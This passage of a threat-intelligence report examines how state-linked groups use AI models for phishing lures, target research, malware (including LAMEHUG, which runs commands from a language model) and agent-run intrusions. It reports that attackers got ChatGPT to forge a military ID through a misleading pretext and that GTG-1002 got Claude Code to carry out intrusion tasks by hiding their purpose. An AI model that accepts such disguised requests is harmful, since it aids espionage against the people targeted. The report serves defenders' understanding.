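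Each technical measure covers only part of the problem. CYFIRMA recommends email authentication for Indian defence addresses, which makes it harder to forge a message from an official domain. Authentication would not have stopped the Changzhou email, because its sender used ordinary webmail and did not forge the university's address. After the language-exam campaign, CYFIRMA advised organisations to set Windows to display full file extensions, but it also found that Windows hides a shortcut's extension even with that setting on. The company's advice to block shortcut files at the mail server, including those inside archives, would have been more useful.

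CYFIRMA also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password. This makes a stolen password less useful, but TA419's fake page could get past one-time codes. Proofpoint therefore recommends passkeys. A passkey works only with the website it was created for, so a victim cannot use it on an imitation. Passkeys do not protect against an implant hidden in an exam notice, nor do they stop an expert from answering an impostor's policy questions by email.

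Proofpoint also advises checking unexpected approaches through a separate channel, as Engler in effect did. Institutions can help by giving people an easy place to report suspicious messages. When a campaign has fewer than ten targets, an organisation may see only one email, and the person being impersonated may be the first to hear of several. By warning colleagues quickly, that person could reach the other targets before they reply.

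### Whether AI wrote these lures

The published accounts of the exam, fitness-test and AI policy campaigns do not mention that the attackers used AI. Some of the lures needed little writing. The Changzhou operators copied an existing notice, and the January 2026 decoy was a locked PDF with nothing to read. If the attackers used a language model, it was most likely for the invitations to policy experts, which required natural English and some knowledge of the field, but a person with both could have written them. The title *Hallucinating Credibility* plays on a common term for false statements by AI models and is not a finding that TA419 used AI to write its emails.

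In the table below, "No" means that the published accounts report no AI use. It does not mean that investigators ruled it out.

| Campaign | Theme | Targets | Attribution and confidence | Reported outcome | AI use reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in lure, first seen May 2025 | Official documents | Indian defence staff | APT36; no level given | No victims reported | No |
| Language exam, December 2025 | Japanese-language test | Indian government, academic and strategic bodies | APT36; no level given | No victims reported | No |
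| Approved documents, January 2026 | Exam papers, according to CYFIRMA | Indian government | APT36; no level given | No victims reported | No |
| Dragon Whistle, May 2026 | Student fitness test | Changzhou University students and staff | UNG0002, medium-high; no state named | No victims reported | No |
| TA419, February and July 2026 | AI policy | US AI policy experts | China-aligned; "likely" serves Chinese intelligence | One known target spotted the fraud; no compromise reported | No |
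| North Korean job lures | Interviews and financial opportunities | Various | Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet and Jasper Sleet | A general pattern across campaigns | Yes, to study job adverts |

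## What AI contributes to lures and target research

To deceive a target, a spy has to learn about them, write to them in the right language, produce any pictures or identities needed for the story, and reply if they answer. State-linked groups have used AI models for each of these tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

When investigators had neither an AI developer's logs nor clear traces in a file, they inferred AI use from the style of a message or how fast a group worked. Those inferences are less reliable, because a careless person or an ordinary script can often produce the same result.

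### Researching a person or an organisation

The evidence on target research comes mostly from AI developers' logs. In February 2026, Google reported that the Iranian group APT42 had used Gemini and other models to look for organisations' official email addresses and to research potential business partners, to give itself a believable reason to get in touch. The group also used Gemini to work out which persona or story might get a particular person to respond.

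UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, focuses on the defence sector. It used Gemini to profile valuable targets and to research major cybersecurity and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. Knowing the salary for an obscure engineering job makes a fake recruiter more convincing. Google acknowledges that this activity blurs the line between professional research and preparation for an attack.

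UNC6418, a group Google has not attributed to anyone, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is the clearest published link between research with a model and a phishing campaign, but it cannot count as a state-linked case without an attribution.

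The link between AI-assisted research and later targeting is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see the group target anyone as a direct result, but soon afterwards the group included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign. It may have been researching targets it had already chosen.

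A patient person with a search engine could have found much of this information. The model probably helps mainly by saving time, which matters most to a group that wants to approach many people with a different story for each. As of its February report, Google had not seen any state-backed group achieve a breakthrough capability with AI.

### Writing and translating

The best-documented case of AI-written lures is UTA0388, a China-aligned group that the security firm Volexity investigated between June and August 2025. The group posed as senior researchers at nonexistent institutions and sent emails that led to an implant called GOVERSHELL. It targeted people in North America, Asia and Europe, using languages including English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German (The Hacker News, 2025).

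OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers the same activity from the developer's side. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with UTA0388. Someone had registered at least one of the accounts with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users wrote in Chinese and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered this consistent with operations serving Chinese intelligence requirements.

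The operators mostly asked for short, polite emails in Chinese, English or Japanese, written as if from an academic, someone in industry or a conference organiser. They often asked for revisions to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a particular institution. OpenAI concluded that the group sought "incremental efficiency" in work it already did, and that the main advantages were fluent language, local detail and quicker corrections. The model gave the group no new offensive capability.

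Fluency in several languages is still an advantage for a small team, which would otherwise need translators. Google points out that people have long relied on poor grammar and awkward phrasing to spot phishing, and that AI can largely remove those signs. But UTA0388's emails had plenty of other mistakes. *Chinese Cyber Espionage Group Leverage ChatGPT*, by the security company Truesec, suggests that AI let the group send many more messages but arguably made them worse. Truesec adds that people easily spot a fake address in their own country but may miss one in a country they don't know.

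Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the group cares about secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group can send either 20 careful emails, each with a 5% chance of success, or 200 sloppy ones, each with a 1% chance. On average the careful emails deceive one person and the sloppy ones deceive two. But suppose also that each careful email has a 2% chance of being reported to a security team and each sloppy one has a 10% chance. If the recipients act independently, the chance of at least one report is:

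careful: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

sloppy: 1 − 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 100%

A spy who hopes to read someone's mail for a year has more reason to choose careful phishing emails than a thief who needs only one quick success and might choose sloppy ones. This doesn't hold if losing a few servers and accounts would do the spy's group little harm.

North Korean groups also seem to be producing lures in bulk. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in October, surveys how the country's most active groups use AI. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft found more than 100 PDF lures that the group Onyx Sleet created in August and September 2026 to phish South Korean users. The files contained details specific to their targets, and their metadata showed that the group made dozens at a time within minutes.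 Microsoft thought it highly likely that an AI platform produced them.

The timestamps alone don't establish that, because mail merge, which offices have used for decades to put names and job titles into a standard letter, can also produce dozens of files in minutes. A language model is a much better explanation if the text of the PDFs differs in substance from one target to the next, but an ordinary script would be enough if only the names and organisations change.

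### UTA0388: a model or a careless person?

Volexity faced a similar problem with UTA0388, because it had the emails and malware but not the logs. It assessed with medium confidence that the group had used automation, "LLM [large language model] or otherwise", to write and send messages, in some cases with little or no human oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that Volexity found the clues persuasive together, though it did not think any single one proved the use of a language model.

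Most of the clues have a plausible explanation that does not involve a model:

| Oddity | Why it could point to a model | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and researchers that do not exist | Models easily invent plausible names | Spies have always invented cover organisations, and a fictitious institution cannot disown the sender |
| Implausible addresses and phone numbers in signatures | Models often fill gaps with made-up examples | A person in a hurry made them up |
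| English, Mandarin and German in one email | The operator could not read everything the model wrote | Someone combined parts of several old emails |
| Different names for the sender in one email | The model invented a new name partway through | Someone reused an email and forgot to change a name |
| Pornographic videos, nonsense text and Buddhist chants packed with the malware | No one checked what an automated process had added | Someone added filler to make each archive look different to security software |
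| Up to 26 phishing emails in three days | Tailored emails usually take time to write | This is about nine a day, which one person could manage |

OpenAI found that the operators had left implausible example contact details in the signature blocks of their phishing content. This matches what Volexity saw in the finished emails and suggests that the operators copied the model's text without reading it to the end.

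The junk files are more striking but less useful as evidence. A model that writes emails does not produce pornographic videos, so a person or another program must have supplied them. Truesec thought the model had probably included the files on its own. That is possible if the group had connected a model to the software that assembled the archives, but a script that added everything in a folder would have done the same.

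The mismatched names are harder to interpret. *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that a Tibetan activist received from an address Volexity had also seen in its investigation. The email contained three different names, which the researchers, at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, took as a sign of possible AI "hallucinations", or invented details. But the World Uyghur Congress had received an almost identical email, with small changes to the sender's location and organisation. A model can easily write a new message for each target, so the repetition looks more like someone editing a template, and people who do that often leave an old name behind.

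Brown and colleagues compare these errors with those of another China-aligned group, which they call SEQUIN CARP. In June 2025 the group emailed Scilla Alecci, a journalist who had coordinated an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad. The email was signed by a supposed whistleblower, Bin Bai, but the sender's displayed name was Hans Witting. Four days later the same address displayed the name of a real China researcher. An X account that Brown and colleagues connected to the operation also used the name Hans Witting. They concluded that the operators were using several identities and had mixed them up, which is a typical human error.

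Investigators can check whether the wrong name belongs to another identity the group uses. If it does, a person probably forgot to switch identities. If the name has no known connection to anything, a model or random generator becomes more likely. This check can mislead investigators who know only part of an operation, because a name from an undiscovered campaign will look random.

OpenAI's logs confirm that UTA0388 used a language model, but not that it sent emails without human oversight. They show people revising drafts, sometimes with care. The operators also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to build lists of targets from web pages and write to each one automatically. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or which model they used if they did. French and German are missing from OpenAI's list of the languages in which the accounts requested phishing content, so the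 French and German emails may have come from another model or an ordinary translation tool. People may have polished the first versions with ChatGPT before a less reliable automated system adapted and sent them. That would fit the evidence, but no one has published evidence of such a system.

### Making images and identities

On July 17, 2025, the South Korean security company Genians detected a phishing email that impersonated a defence institution and asked the recipient to review a draft military identity card. According to Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025), the downloaded file's name included the recipient's name. Opening the file started an infection that could lead to data theft and remote control of the computer.

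There is good evidence that AI made the card. The image's metadata pointed to ChatGPT, and a commercial detector gave a 98% probability that the image was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The metadata is stronger evidence because it identifies a particular service, and the attackers had no obvious reason to fake it. The detector's score is harder to interpret without knowing how often it mistakes ordinary pictures for fakes. According to Genians, ChatGPT normally refuses to copy a military ID, but a misleading pretext can change its response.

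The forgery played a smaller part in the attack than the headlines suggested. According to Genians, the image arrived only after the victim had opened the malicious file, so it could not have persuaded them to open it. It showed them the draft card they were expecting while the malware ran. The email persuaded the victim through its subject, its imitation of an official address and its use of the recipient's name, and Genians does not attribute any of these to AI. A stolen or hand-edited picture might have worked just as well.

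The company's technical report attributes the attack to a state-sponsored group without naming it. In a press release, Genians (2025) linked the attackers to Kimsuky, the North Korean group. Fortune (2025) more cautiously called Kimsuky a suspected North Korean group. The attribution rests on malware and other traces that also appeared in earlier attacks, including one in June on researchers and activists concerned with North Korea. The use of ChatGPT doesn't help identify the attackers, since anyone could have used it.

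A group called GREYVIBE has used AI images more persistently, in lures aimed at Ukraine. Hassan Nejad's *GREYVIBE*, which the security company WithSecure published in May 2026, describes fake Ukrainian adult club websites that infected visitors' phones and computers. The operators also posed as women on the messaging service Telegram, sometimes through local dating channels, and chatted with men before sending them to the sites. Some of the images contained markers of AI generation, and WithSecure found strong signs that the group had used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. The group also used AI to build the club sites and fake security-check pages. Invented pictures have an advantage over stolen photographs because a suspicious target who searches for the original will not find one.

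WithSecure's attribution of GREYVIBE has several parts, with different levels of confidence:

| Question | WithSecure's judgement |
|---|---|
| Who are the operators? | Russian speakers who work broadly in Moscow's time zone |
| Does the activity serve Russian state interests? | It aligns with them (high confidence) |
| Does the group have ties to cybercrime? | Yes (moderate confidence) |
| Does it include current or former criminals? | Yes (low-to-moderate confidence) |
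| How is it related to the Russian state? | Unclear |
| Is it a group already known under another name? | No definitive link found |

Hassan Nejad considers three possibilities: the state absorbed criminals into one of its groups, the criminals work independently on tasks the state sets, or the group is a mixture of the two. WithSecure's term for GREYVIBE, "Russia-nexus", is compatible with all three.

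WithSecure describes three campaigns by GREYVIBE, which used spear-phishing emails, the fake security checks and the adult clubs. It describes two more sets of lures, fake drone charities and an imitation of a Russian military login page, as associated activity, and is still investigating how the charities relate to the group. SC Media wrote of GREYVIBE running "five parallel attack chains", but the campaigns were not all equally active at the same time. The fake security checks were a brief experiment in October 2025, while WithSecure observed the overlap with the charities in March and April 2026. The variety is still notable for a group that WithSecure rates as low-to-moderately sophisticated.

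North Korean groups use AI to create whole identities. Microsoft uses the name Jasper Sleet for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false names. In March 2026 it described how they used a face-swapping app to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and made polished portraits for their CVs. Sometimes the same portrait appeared on several CVs with small changes. Reusing a portrait saved some effort, but an employer or investigator who saw two of the CVs could connect them.

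Other groups invent employers. IntelFusions reports that between June 8 and 12, 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for an AI and blockchain company, then for two more fake companies, each backed by its own websites, social media profiles and industry knowledge. Microsoft inferred from the speed and range of this work that the group was using generative AI. That seems likely, though a large enough team with prepared material could work as fast. The evidence is even weaker for Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky), whose activity showed only "possible" AI-generated voice and video.

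Microsoft also ranked the North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet are at the top, which means they use AI throughout their work, and none of the groups is still at the lowest, experimental stage. The scale measures how widely a group uses AI, so a high rank does not guarantee that its lures are convincing. The scale may also understate AI use that is hard to see. Emerald Sleet ranks lowest, but *The Offline Turn*, by cyberwarrior76, discusses a so far uncorroborated claim by Genians that Kimsuky has been running models on its own servers.

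### Keeping up a conversation

UTA0388's early emails contained a link, but in later waves the operators built trust over several exchanges before sending one. Security researchers call this rapport-building phishing. It takes more effort than a single email because someone has to reply promptly, remember what the invented researcher has already said and keep to the same style.

Language models are well suited to sustaining believable conversations with targets, and Google warned in February that attackers were using them for this. In Google's examples, APT42 used Gemini for research, personas and translation, including help with unfamiliar phrases and references. All of this would be useful in a conversation, but Google did not publish an exchange in which a model wrote the replies. OpenAI's account of UTA0388 likewise describes drafting emails to academic and industry contacts but does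 not mention replies. It is reasonable to suspect that both groups used models to answer their targets, but the public evidence does not show it.

The false job applicants provide much better evidence. A worker who gets a job under a false name has to keep up the deception every day, with colleagues who expect quick and competent answers. Microsoft found that Jasper Sleet used AI to translate messages, draft professional replies, answer technical questions and write code. AI also helped workers keep a consistent tone across email, chat and documents. Some used voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews.

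Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (2026) reports that the company Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews. The cell also relied on a "laptop farm" in the United States, a place where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running so that the workers appear to be in the country. AI cannot replace the laptop farm, which requires a physical site and someone willing to risk prison.

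AI may give some North Korean IT workers skills they lack. Genians cites an August 2025 finding by Anthropic that such workers would have struggled to pass technical interviews or keep their jobs without AI, because of their limited programming or professional English. This is a larger contribution than helping a capable spy write faster. However, Microsoft thinks these operations are probably aimed mainly at earning money, so they are not straightforward espionage. They can still lead to it, since an employee has access to source code and internal documents that an outsider would have to break in to get.

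To catch such applicants, Microsoft recommends that employers check whether a candidate's phone number and social media profiles also belong to other accounts, speak to references by phone or video, and be suspicious of anyone who cannot appear on camera across several interviews. Microsoft has also seen attackers hide their identity with deepfake video, so the camera test will catch fewer people as AI improves. Checking for shared phone numbers should stay useful for longer, because it depends on how the operation is organised rather than on how convincing a face looks.

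### How many people the lures fooled

None of these accounts reports how many people received an AI-assisted lure and how many fell for it. Google lists what APT42 and UNC2970 researched but no resulting victims. Genians does not report whether anyone opened the file with the forged ID. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Volexity did not have enough data to judge whether UTA0388's use of language models had succeeded, though it expected the volume of messages to create many opportunities. Trials of AI-written phishing can count clicks, but they don't measure how many of these groups' real targets were deceived.

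GREYVIBE is a partial exception. Flaws in the group's malware let WithSecure observe its activity for an extended period. The confirmed victims of the adult-club sites included Ukrainian combatants, many of them in Kharkiv. WithSecure withheld sensitive details about the victims. This is understandable in a war, but outsiders cannot judge the scale as a result. It is also unclear how much the AI images mattered, because the men had often chatted with an invented woman before they saw the website, and stolen photographs might have fooled them too.

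Jasper Sleet's job fraud has fooled employers, who hired its workers and kept them on. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts associated with fraudulent IT workers, but that figure doesn't measure how many companies were deceived, because one worker can use many accounts and some workers never get a job. The US government publicly warned employers about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so even a reliable count of the companies fooled today would include some that would have hired the same workers without AI.

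## Malware written with AI

After a lure works, the attackers usually need malware, such as an implant, to collect the information they want. Headlines about "AI malware" can refer to three different things.

With AI-assisted malware, a person designs the program and uses a model for parts of the work, such as finding an error or drafting a function. With AI-generated malware, a model writes most of the code, and the person mainly describes what it should do. The two differ in degree, and the finished program contains no AI in either case. While running on the victim's computer, model-querying malware sends requests to a model and acts on the answers, though people may have written all of the malware's code by hand.

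The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026) uses both labels, "AI-generated" in its headline and "AI-assisted" in its summary.

The most reliable evidence of AI assistance comes from AI developers' logs. In November 2025 Google reported that TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as MuddyWater, had moved from public tools to custom malware and was using Gemini for research to support this work. The operators once asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained their control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

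The clearest state-linked example of AI-generated malware comes from APT36, a suspected Pakistani group. The clearest state-linked example of malware that queries an AI model is a program that investigators tied to Russia's APT28.

### LAMEHUG: commands from a model

On July 10, 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies from someone posing as a ministry official, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that runs CERT-UA, reports that the program gathered basic information about the computer, searched three of the user's folders for Office documents, text files and PDFs, and sent copies to the attackers.

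LAMEHUG stole documents much as other malware does, but it was new in getting some of its commands from an AI model. Its developers wrote descriptions of the tasks in ordinary English, which the program sent through the AI platform Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The program then ran the commands the model returned without checking them.

Google found APT28 using the LAMEHUG malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in June. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists it as the first known malware of its kind.

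The model's contribution was small. A competent programmer could have written the commands in a few minutes, and the model didn't choose the target or decide what to do next. The model also made the program less reliable, because a faulty answer could have spoiled the theft. Google thinks the program probably used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face, so it would have stopped working properly if the platform had cancelled them. Neither Google nor SSSCIP explains why the group accepted these drawbacks. It may have been experimenting. Google later found newer versions, so the group evidently thought the idea was worth pursuing.

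CERT-UA linked the program to APT28 with moderate confidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA gave no reasons for the attribution. Google names APT28 without giving a confidence level or setting out its evidence. Neither SSSCIP nor Google reports how many officials opened the attachment or what the attackers took.

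PROMPTFLUX, another program that queries a model, was an unfinished experiment meant to have Gemini rewrite its code repeatedly. Its author had disabled the function that would have installed the new versions, and the program could not compromise a device. PROMPTSPY, a more capable Android program that Google analysed in May 2026, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. A fixed list of commands would be less reliable, because screens differ between phones and change as people use them. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store. It did not attribute either program to a particular group.

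### APT36: a new variant a day

In March 2026 the security company Bitdefender published *APT36: A Nightmare of Vibeware*, the most detailed public study of a state-linked group's AI-generated malware. "Vibeware" comes from "vibe coding", the practice of telling a model what a program should do and accepting the code with little review. Bitdefender found that APT36 had moved from ready-made tools to a large collection of its own programs and was producing new variants every day.

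The main victims were connected to the Indian government and its embassies in several countries. The group also targeted the Afghan government and some private businesses. It was looking for army personnel records and documents on foreign affairs, strategy and defence. Bitdefender recovered a screenshot of a LinkedIn page that listed Indian employees of an agency connected to the military, which suggests the operators used the site to choose targets.

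Bitdefender called the evidence of AI assistance conclusive. Metadata in the group's projects pointed to code editors with built-in AI, and the programs' status messages often contained emojis. The investigators also found an AI-generated picture on the group's servers, although this is not evidence of who wrote the code.

Many of the programs were poor. One was supposed to steal passwords saved in web browsers, but the developers had left a placeholder where their server's address should have been, so it could never send them anything. Another was supposed to report when an infected computer had last been active, but it reset the time whenever it checked, so the computer would always appear online. Both programs could run without an obvious error, which may be why nobody noticed the mistakes. The developers fixed some weaknesses over the following weeks, including a careless way of storing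 the credentials for one implant's control channel.

Producing a new variant of existing malware every day is much easier than inventing a new program each time. One implant was almost a direct translation of another into a different programming language, with nearly the same commands. Language models are good at this kind of conversion, which previously required a programmer who knew both languages.

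People still carried out the intrusions. Bitdefender read commands that the operators had sent to some of the implants since December 8, 2025, and found frequent typing errors and malformed commands. The operators looked around each network, chose what to take and copied it out by hand. They also kept using established tools such as Cobalt Strike in case the new programs failed.

Bitdefender attributed the activity to APT36 with medium confidence, as CYFIRMA did in the India Post case. The group's usual mix of commercial and open-source tools is fairly weak evidence, because other attackers can get the same tools. A better clue was a custom program for starting implants, which investigators had seen in older campaigns. Some of the files contained the user name "kumar", a common Hindu name, but Bitdefender gave it little weight because it thought the attackers had probably planted it to mislead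 investigators.

### Worse programs, more work for defenders

Bitdefender called APT36's change of approach a "technical regression" because the new programs were unstable and full of logical errors. But it also warned against underestimating the risk, since a flood of mediocre programs can overwhelm defenders.

Most of the victims that Bitdefender identified had several implants on their computers at once, each with its own way of contacting the attackers. If defenders removed one, the others could keep working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-made implant has a 50% chance of going unnoticed for a month and a mediocre one has a 25% chance. If the attackers install four mediocre implants, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the others, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is:

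1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The four bad implants are therefore more likely to keep the attackers inside than the single good one. However, the chance that all four go unnoticed is only 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, so the victim will almost certainly find at least one. Deleting only that file will probably leave the attackers with access, but a search of the whole computer has a good chance of finding the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the implants differ enough that each must be detected separately. Bitdefender argues that rewriting a program in another language doesn't change what it does, so security software that monitors behaviour can still catch it. If one behavioural rule caught all four implants or none, the chance that any went unnoticed would fall back to 25%. Bitdefender concludes that APT36 is trying to evade an older detection method, which recognises known files, and that modern products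 no longer depend on it. The company sells such products, but its argument is sound. APT36's new malware may therefore be easier to deal with than the old for an embassy with good monitoring, but harder for a small office with outdated antivirus software.

Broken programs take up defenders' time too. An analyst has to examine the password stealer to learn that it can't send anything, and someone still has to remove it. If a model can produce a variant in minutes and an analyst needs hours to understand it, attackers can create work faster than defenders can finish it. Bitdefender doesn't report how many hours its analysts spent or how many victims APT36 kept access to because of the extra implants, so the size of this burden is unknown.

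### KONNI, Ukraine and SilkParasite

Three other investigations in 2026 found different uses of AI in malware. Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026) describes an implant from KONNI, a North Korea-linked group that usually targets South Korean diplomacy, academia and government. In May, Google reported on two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. In August, *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) summarised a Bitdefender investigation of spying on governments in Central Asia.

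| Malware | Attribution | Targets | AI's reported role | Certainty about AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KONNI's backdoor | KONNI; no confidence level | Developers with access to blockchain systems | Wrote the script | "Strongly" indicated |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Suspected Russian link; no group named | Ukrainian organisations | Wrote filler code | Presented as confirmed, with some details "likely" |
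| SilkParasite's seven tools | China-linked, medium confidence | Central Asian government bodies | Helped skilled programmers | Medium confidence |

KONNI's lures looked like documents for blockchain projects, with timelines and sometimes budgets. Check Point thinks the group wanted access to development systems and ultimately to cryptocurrency, so this campaign may have been closer to theft than to espionage. People uploaded samples to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal from Japan, Australia and India, which suggests the group was operating more widely than before, although the location of an upload doesn't prove where the victims were.

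The implant was a script that began with a clear description of what it did and had a separate section for each task. Check Point Research found this unusual for malware but acknowledged that tidy structure and comments don't prove that AI wrote the code. It gave more weight to a comment that described an identification number as the permanent ID of the reader's own project. Models often add such notes to show users which values to replace.

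Although the script was written with AI, Check Point could still connect the campaign to KONNI because the delivery method and script names matched the group's earlier operations. One installation script tried to start a program that belonged to an older version and was no longer in the package. Someone probably made that mistake while updating old files, with or without AI.

Two malware programs used against Ukraine, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, were padded with AI-generated code. CANFAIL contained blocks of code that did nothing useful, with comments throughout marking them as unused. Google concluded that someone had probably asked a model for a large amount of inactive code to disguise the harmful part. LONGSTREAM also contained harmless-looking code unrelated to its purpose, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. Google's evidence concerns the filler, so a person could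 have written the harmful parts of both programs.

Bitdefender gave the name SilkParasite to a more skilful operation, which it first detected around October 2025 at a Central Asian government body involved in economic decisions. Over months of investigation, the company found seven remote-access tools, five of them previously unknown. Most were carefully built and downloaded extra functions only when the operators needed them. The Record reported 65 infections with the most widely used tool, but Bitdefender treats that figure as an upper limit because the malware could give one computer more than one identifier.

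According to Zugec, a model did most of the building for APT36, while SilkParasite's programmers did the engineering and used AI to work faster. SilkParasite's tools show possible signs of AI use, though he considers none of them conclusive. One tool still contained test functions, which developers normally remove before release, and an encryption key that looked like a placeholder. Another had an obvious placeholder in its settings. Two of the tools shared nearly the same design in different programming languages.

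The clearest sign of AI use was two plainly AI-generated lures, one presenting a fake energy-cooperation platform and the other advertising computing capacity. They looked low-quality, and Zugec suspects that the operators wanted them to blend in with the mediocre AI content that officials receive every day, though he allows that they may just have been saving effort. The lures show that someone in the operation used AI, which makes it more plausible that the programmers did too, but they are not evidence about the code itself.

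Zugec expects the most capable groups to adopt AI slowly and selectively, because spies want to reach their objective with as few traces as possible. But APT36 also spies, and it chose to produce malware in large quantities. The difference may have more to do with how many good programmers each group has than with what espionage requires.

The contrast between the two cases may also rest on circular reasoning. Zugec treats the quality of SilkParasite's code as a sign that people did most of the work. By that standard, an equally good program written mostly by a model would also look AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. The two cases therefore can't establish that AI-generated malware is always mediocre, and a group that used a better model or tested more patiently could get better results than APT36 did.

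### What comments, emojis and tidy code prove

Tidy code is the weakest of these clues, because professional programmers also divide their work into clear sections and explain it in comments, and many companies require them to. Emojis in status messages are somewhat better evidence, because models often add them and they are unusual in malware. But some programmers like them too, and models learned the habit from code that people wrote. As with the India Post metadata, these clues may not be independent, because a programmer who learned from online tutorials might use emojis, long comments and neat headings together.

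A code comment is better evidence of AI use when the attacker had no reason to write it. Someone hiding malicious code behind filler would not normally label the filler as unused, but a model asked to produce filler might. CANFAIL's comments are therefore better evidence than LONGSTREAM's 32 daylight saving checks, which a person could have copied and pasted. KONNI's comment is good evidence for a similar reason, although a programmer preparing a template for colleagues might have written the same comment.

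Google found a script that criminals had for exploiting a zero-day flaw, with long explanatory notes and a severity score of the kind that security databases assign to known flaws. The score was invented, and a criminal would have had little use for one. Google had high confidence that the attackers used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it did not believe the model was Gemini. The notes and the score mainly show that a model helped write the script. As evidence that a model also found the flaw, Google could point out that models are good at finding this type of logical error, but a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

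An unfilled placeholder is weak evidence of AI on its own, because developers were forgetting to change default passwords and remove test code long before language models existed. The unfilled server address in APT36's password stealer shows that nobody tested the program properly. The missing address suggests AI mainly because Bitdefender found other signs of AI in the same collection.

The editor metadata is stronger evidence that APT36's developers had AI tools available while they worked. It does not show how much of each program a model wrote, because the same editor can complete a single line or produce a whole file. Bitdefender therefore also relies on the speed of production and the pattern of mistakes when it describes the malware as mostly AI-generated.

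The traces investigators see depend on the type of program. A script keeps its comments, which is why Check Point could read KONNI's. Programmers usually compile larger programs into machine code, which removes the comments but generally keeps the messages that the program displays or records. Investigators may therefore still find emojis in those messages after the more informative comments are gone.

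All of these methods work best on careless attackers. A group that reads through its code and deletes a model's notes may leave no sign that it used AI, so the published cases probably overrepresent sloppy work. Bitdefender's low opinion of AI-generated malware may partly reflect this, because better programs are harder to recognise as AI-generated.

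## AI agents that carry out intrusions

APT36's operators manually got malware into networks and worked out what to steal, making typing errors as they went. Since 2025, other groups have handed much of this work to AI agents. Publishers describe such operations as "autonomous", "orchestrated" or "unattended", but these words can mean anything from a person approving each stage to nobody watching.

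### A scale of autonomy

One way to compare the cases is to ask what people still had to do. Four levels cover the published ones:

| Level | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Answers questions and writes text or code | Carry out every action themselves |
| Acting under step-by-step direction | Runs commands on the target's systems | Choose each next step |
| Running stages alone | Completes a whole stage, such as mapping a network, then stops | Review the results and approve the next stage |
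| Running unattended | Goes from one stage to the next without waiting | Set the goal and look at the results later |

Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) includes an example of the first level. Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that targets governments and defence organisations, used generative AI to improve a publicly available program for exploiting a flaw in a WordPress plugin, so that it could scan for vulnerable servers automatically and on a large scale. The AI helped write the program but did not do the scanning itself.

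The scale measures human supervision, not the AI's ability. LAMEHUG, the malware linked to APT28, was unattended because it ran a model's commands without anyone checking them, but it could do only a few simple jobs. A model that only gives advice could contribute much more to an intrusion by finding an unknown flaw. The level of supervision can also vary between stages of an operation.

During 2025, the misuse that Anthropic found moved up the scale. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, described this progression in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In March, attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot. Once Claude Code was available, they used it to write scripts faster. In June, Anthropic identified an attacker at the second level, who used Claude inside victims' networks while people directed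 the work. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September, reached the third level.

### GTG-1002: from target to stolen data

GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

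The operators had built a framework, a program that divided an intrusion into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude Code and kept track of the results. They got Claude to cooperate by hiding what the work was for. The intrusions then followed a regular course:

1. A person entered a target. Claude examined its systems and looked for weaknesses, often working on several targets at once.
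2. Claude wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness, then reported what it had found. A person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
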